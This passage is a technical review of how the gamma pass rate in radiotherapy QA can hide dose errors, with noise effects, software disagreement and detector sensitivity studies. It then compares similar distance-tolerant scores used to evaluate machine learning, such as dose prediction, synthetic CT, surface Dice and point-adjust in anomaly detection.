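In an example from PyMedPhys' *The Effects of Noise on Gamma*, the evaluated dose is 3.5% too high everywhere, and the tolerance is 3%/3 mm with local normalisation. About half the points pass. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1% raises the pass rate to about 99%.

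The noise makes a pass more likely without making the dose more accurate. In the flat part of the field, a stored point now has roughly a 30% chance of reading at least half a percent low, which brings it within tolerance. The search needs only one such point. The chance of finding at least one among the point at the reference position and its eight nearest neighbours is about 95%, and many more candidates lie within 3 mm.

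Noise in the reference works differently, because the software must use each reference dose as it is. Low and Dempsey found that this noise adds noise to gamma in proportion to the ratio of dose noise to dose tolerance. The added noise can raise or lower gamma, so it is not obvious that reference noise raises gamma on average.

Graves and colleagues showed why it does. In a flat region, let $\gamma_0$ be the gamma index without noise and $t$ the random error in the reference dose, in units of the dose tolerance. The new index is $|\gamma_0 - t|$. Small errors in either direction cancel out. But an error larger than $\gamma_0$ carries the reference point past the evaluated dose and out the other side, where the distance counts as positive again. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average becomes

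$$\bar\gamma = \gamma_0\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma_0^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. With a 3% tolerance and 2% noise, a gamma of 0.80 rises to an average of only 0.87.

The pass rate can change much more than the average. When Graves and colleagues added 2% noise to the reference dose of their prostate plan, the pass rate at 3%/3 mm fell from 97.5% to 88.3% in the region that got more than half the maximum dose. About 10% of the points there went from passing to failing, and only 1% went the other way. Nearly all the points had passed at first, so scatter in both directions was bound to produce more new failures than new passes. When they added the noise to the evaluated dose instead, the pass rate at 2%/2 mm rose from 91.9% to 98.6%.

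Those doses were simulated, but in *Effects of spatial resolution and noise on gamma analysis for IMRT QA*, Huang, Pulliam and colleagues (2014) used film measurements of ten clinical plans, four of which had failed their hospital's checks. Adding 1% noise to the film raised the median pass rate at 3%/3 mm by 5.5 percentage points when the film was the evaluated distribution, and lowered it by 15.5 points when the film was the reference.

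The increases were largest for plans that started with low pass rates, and one failing plan gained 17.5 points. This makes noise in the evaluated distribution more dangerous than noise in the reference, even though noise in the reference changed the median more. A hospital may treat a patient with a faulty plan that falsely passes, whereas a false failure leads the physicist to investigate.

Huang and colleagues also increased the scan resolution of the films from 71 to 285 dots per inch. This raised the median pass rate by 2.6 points at 3%/3 mm when the film was the evaluated distribution, but had no consistent effect when it was the reference. Even the coarser scan had a spacing of about 0.36 mm, well within the limit set by the one-third rule. So a finer grid doesn't always make the result more accurate. It removes false failures caused by gaps between points, but on a noisy film it also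 makes the search more likely to find a match by chance.

Low and Dempsey recommended using the measurement as the reference, which avoids these lucky matches when the calculated dose is smooth. Huang and colleagues note that their hospital normally did the opposite. When Miften and colleagues surveyed vendors in 2014, three of the nine products used the measurement as the reference, four used the plan, and two let the user choose.

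### Different software on the same data

Miften and colleagues also sent their test cases to software vendors, and five returned results. The cases included the round field and a clinical plan with its film measurement. At 2%/2 mm, the pass rates were:

| Test case | Benchmark | Range across five vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Round field, 4% threshold | 88.3% | 88.2–89.6% |
| Round field, 5.5% threshold | 55.4% | 53.4–58.5% |
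| Clinical plan, no threshold | 93.0% | 87.2–92.1% |

Including the surrounding area, where points pass easily, made the programs look more consistent than they were. Excluding it widened the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates on the round field from 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

On the clinical plan, three programs gave a pass rate of 92.1%, while the other two gave 87.2% and 88.7%. A clinic that requires 90% would accept this plan with the first three programs and reject it with the other two. Miften and colleagues suspect that the programs differ in how they align the two distributions or handle their resolution. Some vendors' software also required swapping the reference and evaluated distributions.

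Other comparisons found closer agreement, at least on average. In *A critical evaluation of the PTW 2D‐ARRAY seven29 and OCTAVIUS II phantom*, pass rates from two commercial programs differed by an average of 0.5% at 3%/3 mm and 1.1% at 2%/2 mm. *A comparison of three‐film analysis software for stereotactic radiotherapy patient‐specific quality assurance* found mean pass rates between 98.6% and 99.0%, but a quarter of plans scored below 96.9% in one program and below 98.3% in another. Averages are a weak test of agreement here because most plans pass easily in any program, and only the results for plans near the limit are in doubt.

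Some programs also have options to shift the measurement grid automatically and to allow for measurement uncertainty. *Survey of patient‐specific quality assurance practice for IMRT and VMAT* warns that these options can mask clinically significant problems. An automatic shift, for instance, may correct the misplacement that the physicist is trying to detect.

Miften and colleagues conclude that a pass rate is "meaningless" unless it comes with the dose and distance tolerances, the type of normalisation and the inclusion threshold. Their vendor tests suggest that this list is too short, since the five programs gave different results with the same tolerances and thresholds. *Daily Multi‐Leaf Collimator positional error prediction using machine learning* gives more detail. Besides the tolerances, global normalisation and 10% threshold, it reports interpolation to a 1 mm grid, a two-dimensional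 search of each slice, and the software's name and version.

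## Errors that high pass rates missed

A pass rate is only useful if faulty plans tend to get lower pass rates than good ones. To check this, researchers need to know which plans are faulty without relying on gamma, but Hoffmann (2025) points out in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance* that clinics usually have no way of knowing. Some researchers therefore add a seeded error, a fault put in deliberately to see whether the test detects it. Others measure the same plan with a more trustworthy method and treat that result as the truth. Either way, they can then calculate the test's detection sensitivity, the share of faulty plans it flags, and its specificity, the share of good plans it passes.

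Both kinds of study have found serious errors despite high pass rates. There are at least four causes: the point tolerance can be too loose, the failing points can be important but too few to lower the pass rate much, the detector can be too coarse, and the phantom can be too unlike a patient.

### A stuck leaf

The conference abstract *Gamma is a necessary, but not sufficient criteria for comparing dose distributions* describes a simulated fault. The leaves sweep a 5 mm gap across a 10 cm × 10 cm field, but one 5 mm wide leaf in the middle stays still, so the strip in its path gets the wrong dose. The researchers considered the result clinically unacceptable, yet 94.5% of points passed at 3%/3 mm and 97.8% at 5%/5 mm. Varian, which makes treatment machines, partly funded the work.

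A strip 5 mm wide covers 5% of a 10 cm field, so the dose could be wrong along its whole length and the field would still meet a 90% limit. Since 5.5% of the points failed at 3%/3 mm, gamma probably did flag most of the strip, but the 94.5% pass rate doesn't show where the failures were. A stricter point tolerance would help little because the points under the leaf already fail, so the physicist has to check where the failing points are.

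The abstract describes other faults that gamma can miss completely. Every point can pass when the field is 3 mm narrower than planned, or when it has peaks or valleys of dose up to twice as wide as the distance tolerance, such as the 4 mm strip of excess dose described earlier. If every point passes, no minimum pass rate can catch the fault. Swapping the reference and evaluated distributions revealed some of these faults, but not all.

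### Small errors in every beam

*Evaluating IMRT and VMAT dose accuracy* (Nelms, Chan and colleagues, 2013) collects seven real cases in which the usual checks missed a systematic error. At 3%/3 mm, pass rates were above 99% for individual beams and between 93.9% and 100% for whole plans. The action limits at the time were 90% for beams and 88% for plans. The causes included wrong settings in the planning software, limitations of its algorithms, and mistakes in modelling or aligning the phantom. In the worst cases, the dose was off by 31.5% at some points, and the estimated loss of target coverage was 5.5%.

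Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT Quality Assurance* (2021), a white paper from a company that sells detectors and analysis software, describes four of these cases. In one, the planning software modelled the rounded ends of the leaves incorrectly, and the average pass rate was 99.2%. In another, the software's correction for the interlocking edges of neighbouring leaves was inaccurate, and the pass rate was 99.4%. In a third, physicists had set up the software with data from a detector too large to resolve the edges of the beam, and the pass rate was 99.3%.

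The fourth case was a head and neck plan with many very narrow openings between the leaves. The dose was about 5.5% too low across the target, but two detectors gave pass rates of 94.7% and 93.9%. In a 70 gray treatment, a 5.5% shortfall is nearly 4 gray, about what the patient gets in two of the 35 sessions. Sun Nuclear says that only 19% of the points in the target passed when its software used the same kind of measurement to reconstruct the dose inside the patient. The company doesn't give the tolerance it applied to each point, which may have been stricter than the one used for the detectors' pass rates.

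Seven hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens. Nelms, Zhen and Tomé (2011), in *Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates*, tested more systematically whether pass rates predict the dose to the patient. They introduced four types of error into each of 24 clinical head and neck plans, giving 96 data sets. They compared each altered plan with its error-free version, which served as a simulated measurement, so detector faults could not affect the result. They adjusted the size of the errors to produce pass rates common in clinics. For each data set, they calculated how much the error changed the dose to the target, spinal cord, larynx and parotid glands (which produce saliva).

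If pass rates predicted harm, they would have a strong negative correlation with these dose errors. The correlations ranged from −0.295 to 0.653 across tolerances of 3%/3 mm, 2%/2 mm and 1%/1 mm. The strongest negative correlation accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the dose error (r² = 0.087). The moderate correlations were all positive, and some of the largest dose errors came with high pass rates. There were also many false alarms, where a low pass rate came with little change in the dose to the organs.

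A positive correlation, in which plans with higher pass rates are the more harmful ones, can arise when a data set contains two kinds of error. The first is a large error where the dose is low. A global tolerance of 3% allows a 15% error at a point that gets a fifth of the maximum dose. If nine beams each deliver 15% too much to the spinal cord at such a point, all nine can pass while the spinal cord gets 15% more than planned. The second is an error at the edges of the beams, which may make many points fail but barely change the dose to any organ.

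The researchers kept the pass rates within the range that clinics usually see, so the study can't show whether gamma misses gross errors. A narrow range of pass rates also tends to weaken any correlation.

### A phantom that resembles a patient

The uniform phantom in a typical plan check leaves out bone and lung, and *Development and evaluation of an end‐to‐end test for head and neck IMRT* points out that it also leaves out air cavities and the contours of the body.

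The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) in Houston, which audits hospitals that take part in clinical trials, tests more of the process. It mails each hospital a phantom that imitates a head and neck. The staff scan the phantom, plan a treatment, deliver it, and send the phantom back for analysis. According to *On the sensitivity of TG‐119 and IROC credentialing to TPS commissioning errors*, the phantom holds a film and eight small dosimeters, six of them in the target regions. To pass, the hospital must get the dose at those six within 7% of the expected value. The film is used to check that the dose between the target and a nearby organ is within 4 mm of the correct position.

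These tolerances are generous, so a failure usually means a large error, yet failures were still common. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 82% of 1,139 irradiations between 2001 and 2011 passed, and that only 69% would have passed if the dose tolerance had been 5%.

In *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (2014), Kry and colleagues compared hospitals' own checks of their plans with results from this phantom, which they used as the gold standard, for 855 irradiations between 2003 and 2013. Overall, the hospitals' checks detected between 2% and 18% of the plans that failed on the phantom, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. The detection sensitivity of individual methods ranged from 3% to 54%. No limit on the pass rate gave both good sensitivity and good specificity for the devices they evaluated.

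Kry, Glenn and colleagues then tested an alternative in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019). They recalculated the dose from each hospital's plan with a second program and a beam model that did not come from the hospital, then checked how well the recalculation predicted the phantom result. Across 339 phantom results, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as the hospitals' measurements at detecting failures.

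Kry's conference summary of the same work covers 337 cases and gives detection sensitivities of 6% for measurement and 72% for recalculation. Only 18 of those phantoms had failed; measurement detected one and recalculation detected 13. That is a large difference, but the "12 times" figure is imprecise because one more detection by measurement would have reduced the ratio to about six.

Recalculation also raised more false alarms, so Kry compared the methods across all possible limits using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty plan scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recalculation had an AUC of 0.79 and measurement 0.60. Neither method did well on modest errors, where the phantom result was poor but not a failure.

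Recalculation probably had an advantage with these phantoms because many of the failing ones had calculation errors, which a second calculation can expose directly. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites a finding that calculation errors affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones.

### Coarse detectors and small errors

Detectors also differ in how well they find faulty plans. Physicists at one hospital tested several detectors on 24 real plans, 19 of which had failed an earlier check. Their gold standard was a phantom with five ionisation chambers, small gas-filled detectors that measure the dose at a point very accurately. Fifteen of the 24 plans were unacceptable by that standard.

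At 3%/3 mm and a 90% limit, film and a cylinder of diodes each caught nine of the 15. A flat array of diodes caught four or five, depending on the software, when the physicists added all the beams together, but none when they analysed the same measurements one beam at a time. Most beams scored well in both good and bad plans, which fits the finding by Nelms, Zhen and Tomé that pass rates for single beams predict little.

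A single ionisation chamber, which measures only one point, had an AUC of 0.94, and none of the arrays or films did better. The gold standard also consisted of ionisation chambers, which may have raised the single chamber's score, although they were in different positions and in a different phantom. The physicists found no significant difference in AUC between 2%/2 mm, 3%/3 mm and 5%/3 mm on any device. A looser point tolerance required a higher limit on the pass rate. But they had only 24 plans, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

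Bas Ayata, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Gamma Index Sensitivity to Selected Linear Accelerator Mechanical Errors*, ran a larger experiment with seeded errors. They took 25 plans for lung tumours, each delivering 60 gray in only five sessions, and made six faulty copies of each, for 175 plans in total. In four copies, they moved the multileaf collimator's leaves on both sides outward by 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 mm, which widened every opening by twice that amount. In the other two, they rotated the whole collimator by 0.5° or 2°. They report 875 measurements from five systems, although two systems analysed the same deliveries with different software.

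With the usual 90% limit, the looser tolerances missed most of the small errors. EPIQA, which uses a high-resolution flat-panel imager, missed errors of 1 mm or less at 3%/3 mm, 3%/2 mm and 2%/2 mm, but detected errors from about 0.5 mm at 2%/1 mm. Another system, COMPASS, missed even errors of nearly 2 mm at 3%/3 mm.

If the leaves on both sides of a 20 mm opening each move out by 0.25 mm, the opening becomes 2.5% wider and lets through roughly 2.5% more radiation. This increase is within a 3% dose tolerance but not a 2% one.

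With the strictest criterion, 1%/1 mm, even error-free plans typically had pass rates below 90% on four of the five systems. Bas Ayata and colleagues add that their 1 mm dose-calculation grid was too coarse for a 1 mm distance tolerance. They recommend 2%/1 mm as the best balance for this kind of treatment. But with that criterion, error-free plans still typically fell below 90% on two systems, SNC Patient and Octavius 4D, so a hospital using either would need a lower pass-rate limit.

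Their AUC results give a more complicated picture, because they don't depend on the 90% limit. For leaf errors of 0.5 mm, the values were:

| Point tolerance | EPIQA | SNC Patient | 3DVH | COMPASS | Octavius 4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%/3 mm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 3%/2 mm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2%/2 mm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2%/1 mm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
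| 1%/2 mm | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1%/1 mm | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

On three of the systems, pass rates at 3%/3 mm already separated faulty plans from good ones almost perfectly, but the 90% limit was too low to catch the errors. On 3DVH, the pass rate at 3%/3 mm fell by only 1.8 percentage points per millimetre of leaf error, according to the researchers' fitted line, so a 0.5 mm error lowered it by less than one point. Even this small drop separated the two groups, so the good plans must have had very similar pass rates. A hospital could catch such errors at 3%/3 mm with a limit much closer to 100%, but it would have to set that limit using seeded errors on its own equipment.

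COMPASS needed a stricter tolerance. At 3%/3 mm, its pass rate fell more than three times as fast as 3DVH's, but its AUC was no better than guessing, presumably because pass rates for good plans varied enough to obscure the drop. Octavius 4D, which had 729 ionisation chambers, got worse at detecting errors as the tolerance tightened, perhaps because so many points in the good plans then failed that the seeded error added few further failures.

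For 1 mm errors, every system had an AUC above 0.9 with every tolerance. Errors of 0.25 mm were harder to find. EPIQA's AUC stayed at 0.97 or above with every tolerance, while SNC Patient stayed near 0.74 and Octavius 4D never exceeded 0.70. 3DVH used the same diode measurements as SNC Patient but ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, so detection depends on both the detector and the software that processes its measurements.

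No system reliably found the 0.5° rotation error, and only EPIQA reliably found the 2° one. These misses may matter less for the plans tested, because each treated a single tumour near the axis of rotation. A 2° rotation moves the edge of the beam by only 0.7 mm at 2 cm from the axis but by 3.5 mm at 10 cm, so the same error could be serious for a patient with several tumours.

Bas Ayata and colleagues did not calculate how much any of these errors changed the dose to the tumour or nearby organs, so the study shows which leaf errors a hospital could detect but not which would harm a patient. They also tested only errors that widened every opening equally. Random errors in single leaves might partly cancel out and be harder to detect.

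### Tighter tolerances, better detectors and different tests

Stojadinovic, Ouyang and colleagues (2015), in *Breaking bad IMRT QA practice*, defend the gamma index and blame how clinics use it, especially global normalisation. On a detector array, their benchmark plans had an average pass rate of 95.7% at 3%/3 mm with global normalisation. They reanalysed the same measurements with local normalisation and a separate dose tolerance for each of four dose regions. They had to allow errors of 7% in the high-dose region and 40% in the low-dose region to get an average pass rate of 93.4%, so the original 3% tolerance had allowed much larger local errors.

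Tighter tolerances can expose real faults. In *Improvements in treatment planning calculations motivated by tightening IMRT QA tolerances* (2018), Stambaugh, Gagneur and colleagues tried stricter criteria, and far more plans failed or came close to failing than they had predicted from 180 earlier plans. They then investigated and improved their dose calculations, which they might not have done under the old criteria.

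But tightening the tolerance is not enough by itself to catch these errors. Nelms, Zhen and Tomé found no strong link between pass rates and patient dose even at 1%/1 mm. On Octavius 4D, stricter tolerances made the 0.5 mm leaf errors harder to detect.

Sun Nuclear's white paper is a reply to Kry, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. It makes some of the detectors that did badly in the 2019 comparison, while Mobius3D, the recalculation program that did well, belongs to its competitor Varian. Sun Nuclear objects that the comparison used an outdated criterion, 90% of points at 3%/3 mm, whereas Miften and colleagues recommend 3%/2 mm. This objection is reasonable, since both the lung study and the 2013 cases showed that 3%/3 mm misses errors at the usual limits. Sun Nuclear also objects that part of the analysis pooled good detectors with poor ones. This objection is weaker,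 because Kry, Glenn and colleagues also compared recalculation with three types of detector separately, and recalculation did better than all three.

Sun Nuclear also complains that the comparison left out plans that had failed under stricter criteria, which removed some of the errors that measurements had caught. But according to the company's own footnote, Kry, Glenn and colleagues also left out plans that had passed under very loose criteria.

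One of Sun Nuclear's examples supports the case against loose tolerances. Kry presented a plan with an 8% dose error that the company's ArcCHECK detector missed. Sun Nuclear replies that the hospital used 3%/3 mm with a 20% inclusion threshold, and that a 3 mm distance tolerance easily hides this type of error. But Kry was describing what happens in ordinary clinics, so it matters that a hospital used those settings.

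A more fundamental objection is that the phantom and the plan check measure different things. A hospital can fail IROC's test because of how it scanned the phantom, positioned it or calculated the dose inside it. A plan check on a plastic slab mostly tests whether the machine delivers the dose that the software calculated for that slab. A detection sensitivity of 2% to 18% means that a hospital can't take a pass on its own check as evidence that it would pass the phantom test. Kry and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the check is no substitute for the phantom. The figure doesn't mean that plan checks miss more than 80% of delivery faults, because a phantom failure can have other causes.

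Recalculation has the opposite weakness, because it can't detect a fault that occurs after the planning stage. Kry, Glenn and colleagues acknowledge that their recalculation would miss errors in delivery or machine output. Wegener, Abu Rashed and Razinskas note in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation and phantom QA* that measurements can potentially detect delivery errors. Sun Nuclear gives the example of a head and neck patient whose leaf positions never reached the treatment machine. The machine delivered the beams with the leaves wide open, and the patient died. Recalculating the original plan would not have revealed the fault, but measuring the delivered beams would have given a failing result at any of the tolerances discussed here.

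## Distance-tolerant scores already used in machine learning

Some machine-learning systems produce outputs that lie in physical space or time, such as a dose distribution, the outline of an organ or an alarm at a particular minute. A distance tolerance for these outputs has an obvious unit, and researchers have developed several scores that use such a tolerance. They have also tested some of these scores on systems with no skill, and a few of those systems scored surprisingly well.

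### Neural networks that predict dose

Monte Carlo simulation is the most accurate way to calculate dose, but it is slow. Analytical formulas are faster but lose accuracy where a beam crosses lung, bone or air. A neural network trained on simulated doses can be both fast and accurate. Researchers usually test such a network by calculating the gamma pass rate between its predictions and simulated doses for patients who were not in the training data.

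Pastor-Serrano and Perkó (2022), in *Millisecond speed deep learning based proton dose calculation with Monte Carlo accuracy*, introduced an early network of this kind, DoTA. It predicts the dose from a thin proton beam in about 5 milliseconds, while the simulation took about 44 seconds on slower hardware. They used it to recalculate nine full treatment plans and left out points below 10% of the maximum dose:

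| | 1%/1 mm | 2%/2 mm | 3%/3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 95.9% | 99.7% | 99.96% |
| Lowest of the nine plans | 94.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

At 3%/3 mm, only about one point in 2,700 fails, so a much better network could hardly score higher. The strictest tolerance, 1%/1 mm, leaves more room for scores to differ. An analytical formula had an average pass rate of 79.5% at that tolerance on the same plans, 16 percentage points below DoTA.

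The two methods scored much closer together when Pastor-Serrano and Perkó tested single beams at 1%/3 mm and counted every point above 0.1% of the maximum dose. The analytical formula had an average pass rate of 98.7%, and DoTA had 99.4%. In the formula's worst beam, 87.5% of points passed even though some doses were wrong by as much as 80% of the maximum.

Recent work often uses strict tolerances. *PyDoseRT Proton* (Zimmermann, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to DoseRAD2026, a dose-prediction competition. The system calculates dose with an analytical formula, then uses a network to bring the result closer to the simulation. It scored 98.3% in a preliminary hidden test at 1%/1 mm with local normalisation. The competition also measures the average dose error and the error in the dose-volume histogram, which shows how much of each organ receives a given dose.

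Looser tolerances are still in use. *Physics-Guided Radiotherapy Treatment Planning with Deep Learning* (2025) reports a pass rate of 90.5% ± 7.3% at 3%/3 mm for a network that predicts treatment plans. It calculates pass rates separately for points above 10% and above 90% of the maximum dose, so that low-dose points, which pass easily, can't hide a poor result in the tumour.

A tolerance of 1%/1 mm is stricter than the 3%/2 mm that Miften and colleagues recommend for clinics, but the test is easier in other ways because both doses come from a computer, so there is no detector noise, misplaced phantom or machine error. With real detectors, as in the lung study described earlier, even error-free plans often score below 90% at 1%/1 mm. *Beam modelling of Hitachi PROBEAT proton therapy system* (2026), which is a closer comparison with clinical practice, tested a Monte Carlo program and a commercial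 planning system against 2,744 measurements. Their average pass rates were 98.5% and 98.7%, but at the looser tolerance of 3%/3 mm.

A network's 98% pass rate at 1%/1 mm and a clinic's 98% pass rate at 3%/3 mm measure different things, so neither can replace the other. If the simulation models a particular machine incorrectly, a network can reproduce the error and still pass.

### Synthetic CT images

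Planning software needs the density of the patient's tissues, which normally comes from a CT scan. An MRI scan doesn't contain this information, and the cone-beam CT scanner on a treatment machine measures it less accurately. Neural networks can convert either kind of scan into a synthetic CT image. The SynthRAD competitions test how good these images are.

*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra et al., 2026) reports the 2025 results, which draw on scans from 2,362 patients at five European centres. The organisers planned an x-ray treatment and a proton treatment on each test patient's real CT. They then recalculated each plan's dose on the synthetic image and compared it with the original at 2%/2 mm, leaving out points below 10% of the prescribed dose. They also scored a baseline image with only water inside the body outline.

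These are some of the average results for images made from MRI. The intensity error is in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. The organ overlap compares the organs that a segmentation program found in the real and synthetic images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Entry | Intensity error | Organ overlap | X-ray pass rate | Proton pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoalAI (1st) | 65 | 0.78 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
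| SEU & Rennes (11th) | 134 | 0.28 | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| imi-graz (12th) | 146 | 0.45 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Water | 309 | 0.01 | 78.1% | 59.6% |

With the water image, 78% of points pass for x-rays, presumably because most soft tissue is about as dense as water. The 11th-placed entry would meet a 90% limit on average, even though the segmentation program found very different organs in its images. That might be acceptable if a clinic only wants to calculate x-ray dose, but not if it also wants to outline organs on the image.

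Protons are a harder test because they stop at a depth that depends on the tissue in their path, so an error in density moves the far edge of the dose. The last-placed entry did worse than water on protons, even though its intensity error was less than half as large as water's.

Image similarity was an unreliable guide to dose agreement. Rogowski and colleagues say the 2023 competition found a negligible correlation between the two. In 2025, images with larger intensity errors tended to have lower pass rates, but the relationship was stronger for images made from cone-beam CT than for those made from MRI. The rank correlation between intensity error and pass rate was −0.81 for cone-beam CT and −0.50 for MRI with x-rays, and −0.71 and −0.52 with protons.

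Rogowski and colleagues also found almost no correlation between errors in the dose-volume histogram and any other measure, including gamma. They take this to mean that the histogram reflects something clinically relevant that the other measures don't. But the teams' averages don't fit a near-zero correlation well. For x-ray plans on images made from MRI, the average histogram error rises from 0.011 for the winner to 0.086 for the last-placed team, while the pass rate falls from 98.3% to 82.5%, so the near-zero correlation needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

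The competition also removes some displacement before scoring. A patient's anatomy can change between the MRI and the CT, so a synthetic image can be correct and still disagree with the reference. According to *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision* (2026), the 2023 competition only aligned the scans rigidly, without changing their shape, while the 2025 evaluation also used deformable registration, which warps one scan to fit another.

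Rogowski and colleagues explain that the organisers fitted the reference CT to the patient's MRI or cone-beam scan. This fit did not use the network's output, so the warping does not help a network that puts an organ in the wrong place. By contrast, the program described earlier used the result to choose its correction, because it matched two doses wherever the pass rate was high.

### Surface Dice

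An expert can take four hours or more to outline the organs that radiation should spare in a head and neck patient. In *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018) trained a network to draw these outlines for 21 organs. They expected a person to check and correct the outlines, so they wanted a score that reflected how much of an outline needed redrawing.

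The usual score, the volumetric Dice coefficient, is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. It depends heavily on the size of the organ. If an outline is 2 mm too large all the way round, a spherical organ with a radius of 50 mm scores 0.94, while one with a radius of 5 mm scores 0.53.

Nikolov and colleagues' alternative, surface Dice, measures the share of the boundary that lies within a tolerance $\tau$:

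$$R = \frac{|S_1 \cap B_2| + |S_2 \cap B_1|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the network's surface and the expert's surface, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the regions within $\tau$ of each surface, and the vertical bars mean area. Suppose the network's surface has an area of 100 cm², of which 90 cm² is within $\tau$ of the expert's. The expert's surface has an area of 110 cm², of which 96 cm² is within $\tau$ of the network's. The score is (90 + 96)/(100 + 110), or 0.89, so roughly 11% of the boundary needs correcting.

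The formula checks each surface against the other. If the network draws the organ correctly but adds a stray blob elsewhere, every part of the expert's surface still has a match nearby. But the blob's surface has no match, so the score falls. A one-way search like gamma's can miss this kind of error, as it did with the 4 mm strip of excess dose.

Nikolov and colleagues set the tolerance for each organ at the 95th percentile of the distances between different oncologists' outlines. About 95% of one expert's boundary should then lie within tolerance of another's, so an expert would score roughly 0.95. They tested the network and a group of radiographers on 24 scans. The network's average score was within five percentage points of the radiographers' on 19 of the 21 organs. It did worse on the brainstem and the right lens.

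The method gives the loosest tolerances to organs with unclear boundaries, because experts disagree most about those, even if a misplaced outline there would do as much harm as elsewhere. Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that variation between experts may have widened the tolerances in the network's favour.

Surface Dice also has a sharp cut-off. The outline that is 2 mm too large scores 1 if the tolerance is 2.5 mm and 0 if it is 1.5 mm. Beyond the tolerance, an error of 3 mm counts the same as one of 3 cm. Treating these errors alike is reasonable for estimating how much redrawing is needed, although the researchers had not yet tested how well the score predicts the time saved. It is less suitable for judging danger to the patient.

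### The point-adjust rule

Anomaly detectors monitor streams of readings, such as server load or spacecraft telemetry, and flag the moments when something seems wrong. Researchers usually grade them by precision, the share of flagged time steps that are anomalous, and recall, the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

A fault can last for hours, but an operator may need only one alarm. Researchers therefore adopted the point-adjust rule, which counts every step in an anomalous interval as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) traces the rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues.

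Suppose a series has 10,000 steps, including one anomaly that lasts 500 steps, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. On average it flags 5 steps inside the anomaly and 95 outside:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point-adjust | 5% | 1% | 0.02 |
| With point-adjust | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |

The detector has more than a 99% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. When it does, the program counts 500 correct flags against 95 false alarms. If the anomaly lasted only 10 steps, the same detector would hit it less than 10% of the time. The rule therefore inflates the score for random guessing most when anomalies are long.

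*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores can look state of the art under this rule. Without the rule, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods, so the rule may have hidden how little those methods had achieved.

The rule's original purpose justifies the gain in recall, since one alarm may be enough, but not the gain in precision, because the operator still has to deal with 95 false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that researchers could calculate precision before the adjustment. In the example, precision would stay at 5% and F1 would be about 0.1.

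Several replacements restrict the credit in other ways. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes one version that counts each anomaly once, however long it lasts, and another that gives credit only if the detector responds within a set number of steps. With a limit of 10 steps, the random detector's chance of success in the example falls from over 99% to about 10%. Kim and colleagues' replacement, PA%K, requires the detector to flag at least K% of the interval. In Lyu's test on artificial data, random scores got an F1 of about 0.9 under point-adjust, 0.28 under PA%K with K set to 20, and 0.18 with K set to 50.

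Other replacements, such as the affiliation score and volume under the surface (VUS), give credit for flags close in time to an anomaly. VUS puts a buffer around each anomaly, gives partial credit inside it, and combines the results over many buffer widths and thresholds. VUS-ROC is based on the AUC described earlier, and VUS-PR is based on precision and recall.

Lyu tested whether random guessing could do well on these measures. For each of 250 series, Lyu took the best score from six real detectors and checked whether detectors with no skill could reach 90% of it. Lyu also shifted correct answers in time to see how much displacement each measure forgave:

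| Measure | Random success, one attempt | Random success, best of 41 | Shift forgiven, in anomaly lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of series | 98% | 4 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 60% | 2 |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 2% | 14% | 0.5 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% | 0.5 |

A single random attempt is unlikely to score well on any of these measures, but researchers sometimes run a method several times and report the best result, which inflates some measures much more than others. A random detector has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but because each series has only one anomaly, the AUC varies widely between attempts and the best of many can be high. The detector's precision stays close to the share of steps that are anomalous, typically 0.34% in these series, so repeated attempts raise it little. Noise makes a gamma search more likely to find a match by chance, much as repeated attempts raise the best AUC.

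Lyu recommends VUS-PR but warns that it isn't safe everywhere. On another set of series, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded 25% of the time.

Lyu attributes the problem to scores that forgive displacement. This explanation fits the table, but it doesn't account for the original point-adjust rule, which forgives a shift of only half an anomaly length. Under that rule, the best of 41 random attempts still succeeded on about 76% of series, because the rule extends one lucky hit over the whole interval.

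### Earned and unearned credit

One way to detect unearned credit is to find out what a system with no skill would score, and subtract it. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes this for VUS, because widening the buffer can raise the score without any improvement in detection. It borrows a correction from research on clustering:

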